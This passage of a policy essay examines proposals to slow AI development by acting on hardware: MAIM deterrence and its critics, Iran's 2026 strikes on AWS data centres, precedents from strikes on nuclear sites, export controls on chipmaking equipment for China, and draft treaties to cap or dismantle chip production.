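Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* described what states might do to each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it might destroy them. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. If every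 state expects this, none should try for a monopoly. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

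The three authors expected states to begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres come late in the sequence, and the authors thought them probably unnecessary. Threats against targets unrelated to AI come after that. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and shows it how seriously the other side takes the matter.

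Chip factories play a small part in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which mentions them as one possible target of covert sabotage. Otherwise it treats chips as goods that governments should track, much as they track enriched uranium, and recommends making more of them in the United States in case Taiwan's supply is lost. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the chip supply chain is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

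That is plausible, but blocking the supply would take effect too slowly for MAIM's purposes and would do little against a project that was already close to success. Hendrycks and Khoja most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence. By the earlier calculation, a six-month stop in new chips would delay AI by less than three months, and the delay would begin only once data centres had installed the chips they had already bought.

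### Can a rival see the line, and would sabotage work?

Deterrence needs a limit that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks has suggested setting it at the point where thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this comes very late. Ordinary automated programming differs little from fully automated AI research, and a laboratory could move from one to the other in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers also cannot predict how capable their next model will be, so a foreign government is even less likely to know.

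Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague limit can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas the automation of research has been increasing gradually for years, and no government has publicly identified a point at which it became intolerable.

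The main criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is that even a clear limit is useless if rivals cannot tell when someone crosses it. A state with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but think any race to superintelligence would create it. They want inspections and ways to verify where chips are, and they expect states to accept these only under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular because the threat is supposed to get states to accept inspections, but nobody can make a precise threat without the information inspections provide.

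Sabotage may also have limited effect. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both kept making progress, but more slowly, and none of the games ended with AI development halted.

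Delay may be too weak a threat to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the plan, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. Their reply is fair if the aim is only to slow AI, because sabotage that fails as a deterrent can still cause a delay.

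### Retaliation and dispersal

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation is less reliable and a victim may not know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need reliable retaliation or a known attacker, because sabotage disrupts the project whoever is responsible. Their reply addresses whether the attack works but not how the victim would respond, and the most likely victims have nuclear weapons.

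A threatened state could also spread its computers out or put them underground. MAIM's supporters ask states not to do this, because a project that nobody can reach would provoke panic. They also think that protecting everything would take so much time and money that a developer would lose its lead. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists what a government would do if it took MAIM seriously, including building data centres in remote places and deliberately using less than the best cybersecurity. Weaker cybersecurity would be hard to justify at home, since it would also make the models easier for criminals to steal.

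Delaney has also put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

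Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By Delaney's definitions, that chance should be 42%, because the second step already includes a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China attacks and AI slows but the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in a wider war. All of these figures rest on one person's judgement.

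### From theory to planning in 2026

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes. It recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. According to Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the options Stokes wants officials to consider include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

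Stokes admits that a strike could lead to full-scale war. He also argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The second point weakens the case for a strike, because the less decisive AGI is, the harder it is to justify risking a war to prevent it.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run Global Times, responded that China should treat an American strike on its AI data centres as a declaration of war and hit back at American bases, data centres and targets in the United States itself, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Hu, who holds no government post, said the warning was meant as a deterrent. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over data centres that might be used for AGI. At the time, the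 American and Chinese governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

Nobody knows how China or the United States would react to an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that the reaction would depend on how much the victim's armed forces relied on AI. Leaders might also consider an attack on machines less serious if it killed few people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might accept even the risk of nuclear war.

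States are likely to misjudge their relative strength because AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two states could each believe that they would win a war. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI keeps its deterrent and has much less reason to attack. But a state that wrongly feared losing its weapons might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

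Some RAND analysts would rather make attacks pointless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is not meant to slow AI down. If governments follow this advice, strikes on data centres will do less to slow AI development.

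### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher at Georgia Tech describes the attack as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in a war.

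More attacks on data centres followed. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck the data centre of an Iranian state bank in Tehran on March 11. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the strikes were meant to find out how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military runs some work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models, though outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected it. They may well not have, because American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on military bases unless they have special permission. RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests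 in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, so the usual backup plans failed (TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software went down across the region. About 60 AWS services were affected at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. At the end of April, 37 were still listed as disrupted in the UAE, and Amazon expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take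 several months* (2026)).

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon gave no date for full recovery. The Renesas chip factory that burned in 2021 returned to its previous output in about half the time that had passed since the strikes.

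Amazon's customers recovered much sooner than its buildings. Most were able to restart in other regions from backups or data they could still reach, according to the AWS notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. A chip designer that loses its foundry can't switch to another the way a bank can move its software from Dubai to Frankfurt.

There is no report that the strikes delayed the training of any leading AI model. They hit ordinary cloud computing, and the largest AI developers train mainly in the United States. The strikes did not visibly reduce investment either. In September Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026. In the longer term, the strikes could change where and how companies build. Developers plan a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to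 Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. One small attack was enough to start discussion of the hardening that MAIM's supporters hoped to avoid.

Under the laws of war, a data centre used only by civilians is protected, and one run by an army is a lawful target. Most large ones may serve both. According to RUSI's analysis, an attacker usually cannot find out whether a centre has military users, because cloud companies do not publish lists of clients and can move work between sites. Even when there is a military user, the military gain has to outweigh the harm to civilians, including lost data and failures in other services. The analysis concludes that hosting some American or Israeli military work probably would not have justified the harm in this case. A strike to prevent superintelligence would be even harder to justify, because no war would be under way.

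### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

Strikes on nuclear facilities are the closest precedent for destroying a plant to delay a rival's technology. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. For years many people took the raid as proof that a single strike could end a weapons programme.

However, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, uranium enrichment, but it also turned a hesitant effort into a secret and much better-funded weapons programme. That programme was close to success a decade later, when defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

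Iran learned from Osirak and spread its enrichment plants across several sites, one of them inside a mountain. Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this delayed the nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Eight months after the bombing, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. That war had aims beyond the nuclear programme, but lasting success in 2025 would have removed one of the main arguments for it.

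Syria, however, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. American officials believed North Korea had helped build it, so Syria probably could not have replaced it alone. Syria was also soon fighting a civil war.

These few cases suggest that a strike delays a programme for long only if the owner cannot rebuild, or if someone keeps watching and is ready to act again. AI projects are more like the Iraqi and Iranian programmes. The knowledge is in people and files, the equipment is for sale, and an attack would probably convince the government to put more money into the project and hide it better. Leading-edge fabs are more like the Syrian reactor, because no country can build one without foreign machines. Yet a country that lost its fabs would also want to replace them, and could do so in three to five years if it was on good terms with ASML and the other toolmakers.

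### How the three kinds of target compare

The growth rates used earlier show how the effects of losing chips and losing fabs would differ over time. Suppose that in one case half the world's AI chips disappear overnight but the fabs keep working, and in the other all the chips survive but no new ones arrive. Algorithms improve at full speed in both cases.

| Loss | Delay at once | After one year | After two years |
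|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing chips, fabs intact | 4 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| All new chips, existing chips intact | None | 5 months | 11 months |

Losing data centres slows AI development immediately, but the effect fades because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. The effect of losing fabs starts later and grows steadily. Even the loss in the first row, half the world's AI chips, is far beyond what MAIM envisages, since those chips are spread over many sites in many countries. Two years after a war that caused both losses, AI would be about 15 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

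An attack on one developer is more practical than an attack on fabs and has a sharper effect on that developer. If a laboratory growing as fast as OpenAI lost nine-tenths of its chips, it would immediately fall about 11 months behind schedule. It could then rent replacements, since others hold most of the world's AI chips. If a government paid for this or ordered it, the laboratory might recover most of the loss within months. Its competitors would lose nothing, so world progress would hardly slow.

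The table sets out the other differences.

| | Leading-edge fabs | AI data centres | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A few sites | Many sites in many countries | A handful of leading companies |
| Owners | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Mostly private companies |
| When the effect begins | After three to six months | Immediately | Immediately |
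| Time to replace | Three to five years | Months to about two years | Months, if staff and model weights survive |
| Harm to the rest of the economy | Trillions of dollars a year if Taiwan's stopped | Regional failures in banking and other services | Mainly the loss of AI services |
| Risk of war | Very high, and most likely over Taiwan | Very high if the site is in the United States or China | Very high, with more civilian deaths |

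AI laboratories are worse targets for an attack than data centres or fabs. An attack on their offices would kill civilians and leave the model weights intact, and researchers at other companies would continue the same work. A government can use the law to close a laboratory only on its own territory.

The choice between attacking fabs and data centres depends on the purpose. Enforcing a treaty against a single secret cluster requires action against that cluster, and destroying fabs to do so would needlessly deprive the world of phones and cars. But destroying data centres does little to achieve a long worldwide slowdown while fabs can supply replacement chips. The two kinds of attack differ even more in economic harm than in the delay they cause. Iran's strikes on data centres disrupted services in two small countries, whereas Bloomberg estimates that a year without Taiwan's exports would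 cost about 5% of world output.

Neither data centres nor fabs are clearly the target less likely to start a war. The most important AI data centres are in the United States and China, so if either country struck the other's, it would be attacking the home territory of a nuclear power. The most important fabs are in Taiwan. China could hardly attack them without starting the war that the United States has prepared for, and the United States would be attacking a partner, which is why the Broken Nest debate became so bitter.

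Because of MAIM's weaknesses, MIRI suggests moving the limit back from automated research to something outsiders can see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Fabs are slow to build and hard to hide, so a state would have years of warning instead of weeks. However, such a limit would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI.

Focusing on chip production would also give states options besides threatening an attack. The United States cannot order a Chinese laboratory to stop, but the companies that make the best chips and chipmaking machines are all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Governments there can restrict what those companies make and sell without using force.

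## Export controls on chipmaking equipment for China

Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands, later joined by Japan, have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to hold back a country's chip factories without force. The three governments want China to fall behind in advanced chips and AI while their own industries keep growing. Although they are not trying to slow AI everywhere, the results of their controls are the best evidence of how much a shortage of machines can slow a determined country.

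### How the controls grew

In 2018 American officials began working with the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). The Dutch withheld ASML's export licence the next year, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese fab. Chinese fabs therefore rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses longer-wavelength light and prints coarser patterns. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, sharpen the image by passing the light through a film of water. Fabs can also use multipatterning, which splits a layer's pattern across several exposures when it is too fine to print at once. Multipatterning lets DUV machines make advanced chips, but it is slow and expensive and causes more defects.

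At first, the United States restricted individual companies. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. In 2020 the department extended the rule to any factory in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Nearly every fab uses some American equipment, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

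In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips to China as a whole. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion scanners two months later. In December 2024 the United States extended its restrictions to high-bandwidth memory and tools for advanced packaging, and added 140 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

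American policy has been less consistent since then. In July 2025 the Trump administration dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. It has let Nvidia sell some AI chips in China in return for a share of the proceeds. In December 2025 it approved sales there of the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, although Chinese companies had to wait months to order it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. CNAS argues that these reversals have made the controls look negotiable to America's allies.

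### What China can still buy

China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator in a news story reposted by the blog intuitivefred888 (2026). In 2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers legally sold China $38 billion of equipment, 66% more than in 2022. These sales made up nearly 39% of their total, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Some of the equipment went to fabs that make older kinds of chips, but many tools can make both older and newer kinds.

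The Congressional Research Service cites two reasons China could buy so much. First, new rules take time to write, which gives Chinese firms warning and a chance to stockpile. Second, the Entity List covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was not listed, so it could keep buying American tools.

Maintenance is another large gap in the controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. *Lithography War*, by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who has worked in lithography for 30 years, estimates that about 350 immersion scanners are running in China.

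The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close much of both gaps. It would ban selling immersion scanners and other important tools to China's advanced fabs, or servicing them there, and would give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology. The Senate's version, attached to the annual defence bill, would ban the sale of immersion scanners to all of China.

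Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised", and his trade minister travelled to Washington on December 9 to argue against it, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. Congress had not yet voted when the minister left, and the bill may be postponed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

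### What Huawei and SMIC can make

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of these chips and compares it with Nvidia's. The table's 2025 share comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* called this very aggressive, at double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now believes it was about right.

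| Year | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 4.5 million chips | About 5% |
| 2026 | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) | 5.9 million chips (23 million H100e) | Under 4% |
| 2028, with Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100e | Nearly 100 million H100e | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million H100e | Nearly 100 million H100e | About 11% |

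Tom's Hardware counts 1.65 million AI chips from all Chinese companies in 2025, about twice Huawei's number. Even if Huawei's rivals doubled China's computing output in 2026, that output would still be under a tenth of Nvidia's.

The lack of EUV machines limits how good each chip can be. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

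Defects also limit how many large chips SMIC can make. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of working dies is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Neither company publishes its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei cut its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to raise the yield. At the assumed defect rate, the smaller size would raise it from 18% to 35%.

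Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use HBM Huawei stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled since. Many processor dies in earlier Ascend chips were also foreign, because Huawei had obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 is therefore higher than Chinese factories could have managed alone.

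CXMT plans to expand its HBM production, which forecasts used by Epoch AI show growing from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM would then shrink from 73 times to 11 times in two years. Huawei's share of computing power would still stay low, because Nvidia's chips would do far more calculations per gigabyte of memory.

China has made less progress on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines for advanced lithography until after 2030. Huawei is trying to do without such machines by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another. It says stacking raised transistor density by 54% in its 2026 phone chip. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for joining the layers.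 But stacking is harder in large AI chips, which run much hotter and have more defects, and Huawei plans to use it in them only from 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a much denser process.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese developers also use many smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe shipments totaling nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that these cases represent about a quarter of all smuggling. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by their typical sales. Together, the two methods suggest that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

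Trade records suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million.

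### Why Chinese models are so close

In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a lag of nearly 10 months at the end of 2024 on a different index.

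The true gap may be larger than these figures. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have used in training. American laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models.

A large gap in chips can also amount to a lag of only about a year. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* puts the shares at roughly 75% and 15%. The United States therefore has five to seven times as much. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a country with that much less computing power but equally good algorithms would be 10 to 12 months behind. That nearly matches the lag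 on private benchmarks. If the real lag is only three months, Chinese developers must be making up the other seven to nine months somehow.

Chinese companies have access to more chips than China owns. American rules generally allow them to rent computing power in foreign data centres, which doesn't count towards China's share of computing power. Smuggled chips are also easy to miss in trade statistics.

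Developers with few chips also have more reason to write software that uses them efficiently. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links to other chips. Barnett's study of training innovations suggests that many such innovations need little hardware to develop.

The rest probably comes from following others. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), copy published techniques, and skip experiments that others have already tried. Skipping experiments could save a lot of computing power, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes.

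Chinese-made chips have contributed little to the success so far. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

The chip shortage also affects China's capacity to run AI models more than the quality of its best model. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although lower prices may explain part of the difference. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

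### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls think they set China back several years. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit both the number and quality of the chips it can make. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also rejects the idea that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Chinese state invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015 and gave $1.3 billion to another toolmaker, Naura, in 2021, before the broad controls began. CSIS adds that Chinese firms have progressed most in areas without controls. CXMT's rapid expansion fits this argument, since the company could still buy American tools.

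Critics reply that the controls give Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has sales to protect, but the argument is reasonable, because a fab that cannot buy a Dutch machine has to buy a Chinese one and help its maker improve it. The same is true of AI chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix.

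The two sides disagree most sharply about servicing. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) argues that without servicing, Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. The lithography engineer thinks ending it would be a disaster for the United States, because Chinese toolmakers could then take apart and study 350 of ASML's machines and collect the data they produce. The engineer would rather keep selling China some scanners, since fabs will not choose an untested Chinese machine while they can buy ASML's. Even Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, though the engineer considers them as good as ASML's.

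Both predictions about servicing could come true, with Chinese output falling first and Chinese toolmakers catching up later. In that case, ending servicing would make sense for a government that cares mainly about the next three years, and much less sense for one that cares about the next fifteen.

If the controls are working, Huawei's share of computing power should fall towards 1% by 2028 as its foreign memory chips run out, and SMIC should still be making chips at the 5- to 7-nanometre level in 2030. The gap between American and Chinese models should also widen as training takes more computing power than smugglers can supply. The gap has narrowed so far, which counts against the supporters' case, though China was still using up its stockpiles then.

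If the critics are right, CXMT should meet or beat its targets, and Chinese immersion scanners should be in regular use by about 2030, leaving foreign governments little to withhold. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, 14 to 20 times as much as in 2026. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

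On processors, the evidence so far favours supporters of the controls, since China has no substitute for EUV machines. The evidence is weaker on memory, where the controls came late and left out the most important Chinese company. But China can fall further behind Nvidia and still build much more AI, and for slowing AI as a whole, the total amount built matters more than how far China is behind.

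### What would change if the limits covered every country

The small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence about how a worldwide limit on chips would affect AI development. Chinese developers have been able to smuggle chips, rent them abroad and learn from stronger models because chip production and AI research kept growing elsewhere. If every country faced the same limit, Chinese developers would have no unrestricted market in which to buy or rent chips, and no faster developers to learn from.

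The controls on China have probably had very little effect on AI worldwide. TSMC can sell all the advanced chips it makes, so most of the chips China could not buy will have gone to other buyers. At the growth rates used earlier, AI would be less than three weeks behind even if the controls had permanently removed a tenth of the world's AI chips.

Restricting machines also works slowly. SMIC has kept improving its processes for seven years without EUV. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines to everyone, fabs would keep using the ones they have. If the world's output of AI chips stayed at its present rate for two years, the stock of chips would still grow to 2.8 times its present size, compared with 6.25 times if the stock kept growing at its old pace. This would delay AI development by about 5 months, less than half the delay from a complete halt. The delay would be shorter if designers got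 more computing power out of each wafer.

A worldwide limit on machines would be easier to check than the present controls, because ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025. Hoarding would be a bigger problem, because announcing the limit in advance would give every chipmaker and AI company a reason to stock up, much as Chinese firms bought 13 million stacks of memory when they expected a new rule.

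A worldwide limit would also be far harder politically. The Dutch government is already fighting to protect ASML's sales to China, which make up about 20% of the company's total, and a worldwide limit would threaten much of the other 80%. The United States would have to hold back its own companies after years of trying to keep them ahead. For now, the three governments could impose the limit on China by withholding machines, but if Chinese toolmakers succeed in the 2030s, the limit will work only with China's agreement.

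## Proposals to close or limit chip factories by agreement

Export controls hold back one country while fabs everywhere else continue to grow. A few writers want a treaty that would close or supervise fabs in every country, starting with an agreement between the United States and China. They disagree mainly about whether the world should keep making AI chips under inspection or stop making them.

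### Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger made the most sweeping proposal, which is to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. He prefers this to the two choices about AI presented in a documentary he had just seen, which he summed up as governments spying on everyone or terrorists killing billions of people with biological weapons.

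The plan covers leading-edge fabs, their most important suppliers and the chips already in data centres. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger thinks other countries might follow if the United States and China agreed. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead and racing so hard to build superintelligence.

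Krueger claims that this would require much less surveillance than controlling how people use AI. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments will have to watch more and more people. Without a chip industry, they might need to watch only the people who know how to rebuild it. That is still many thousands of people, but far fewer than the number who own a computer.

The claim depends on finding nearly all the existing chips. If governments missed 1% of about 50 million H100 equivalents, half a million would remain. Someone who gathered them in one place could repeat the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, in about a month. The missing chips would more likely be scattered in small lots, but governments would still have to search for them.

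Krueger warns that the plan becomes less effective with time, as chipmaking technology spreads, chips accumulate and models improve. At the growth rates used earlier, if governments waited a year, the 1% they missed would be 7.5 times as useful for training.

The plan also puts no limit on research into algorithms. Suppose governments closed the fabs and removed 99% of the chips, while algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Effective compute would return to its present level in about four years, or in about eight if the shortage of chips halved the pace of research. This temporary delay would be much longer than the delay from closing the fabs alone.

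### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would restrict algorithms as well as chips but let the fabs stay open (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as did an earlier draft by other writers, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

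Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have a veto on a governing council, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
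| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
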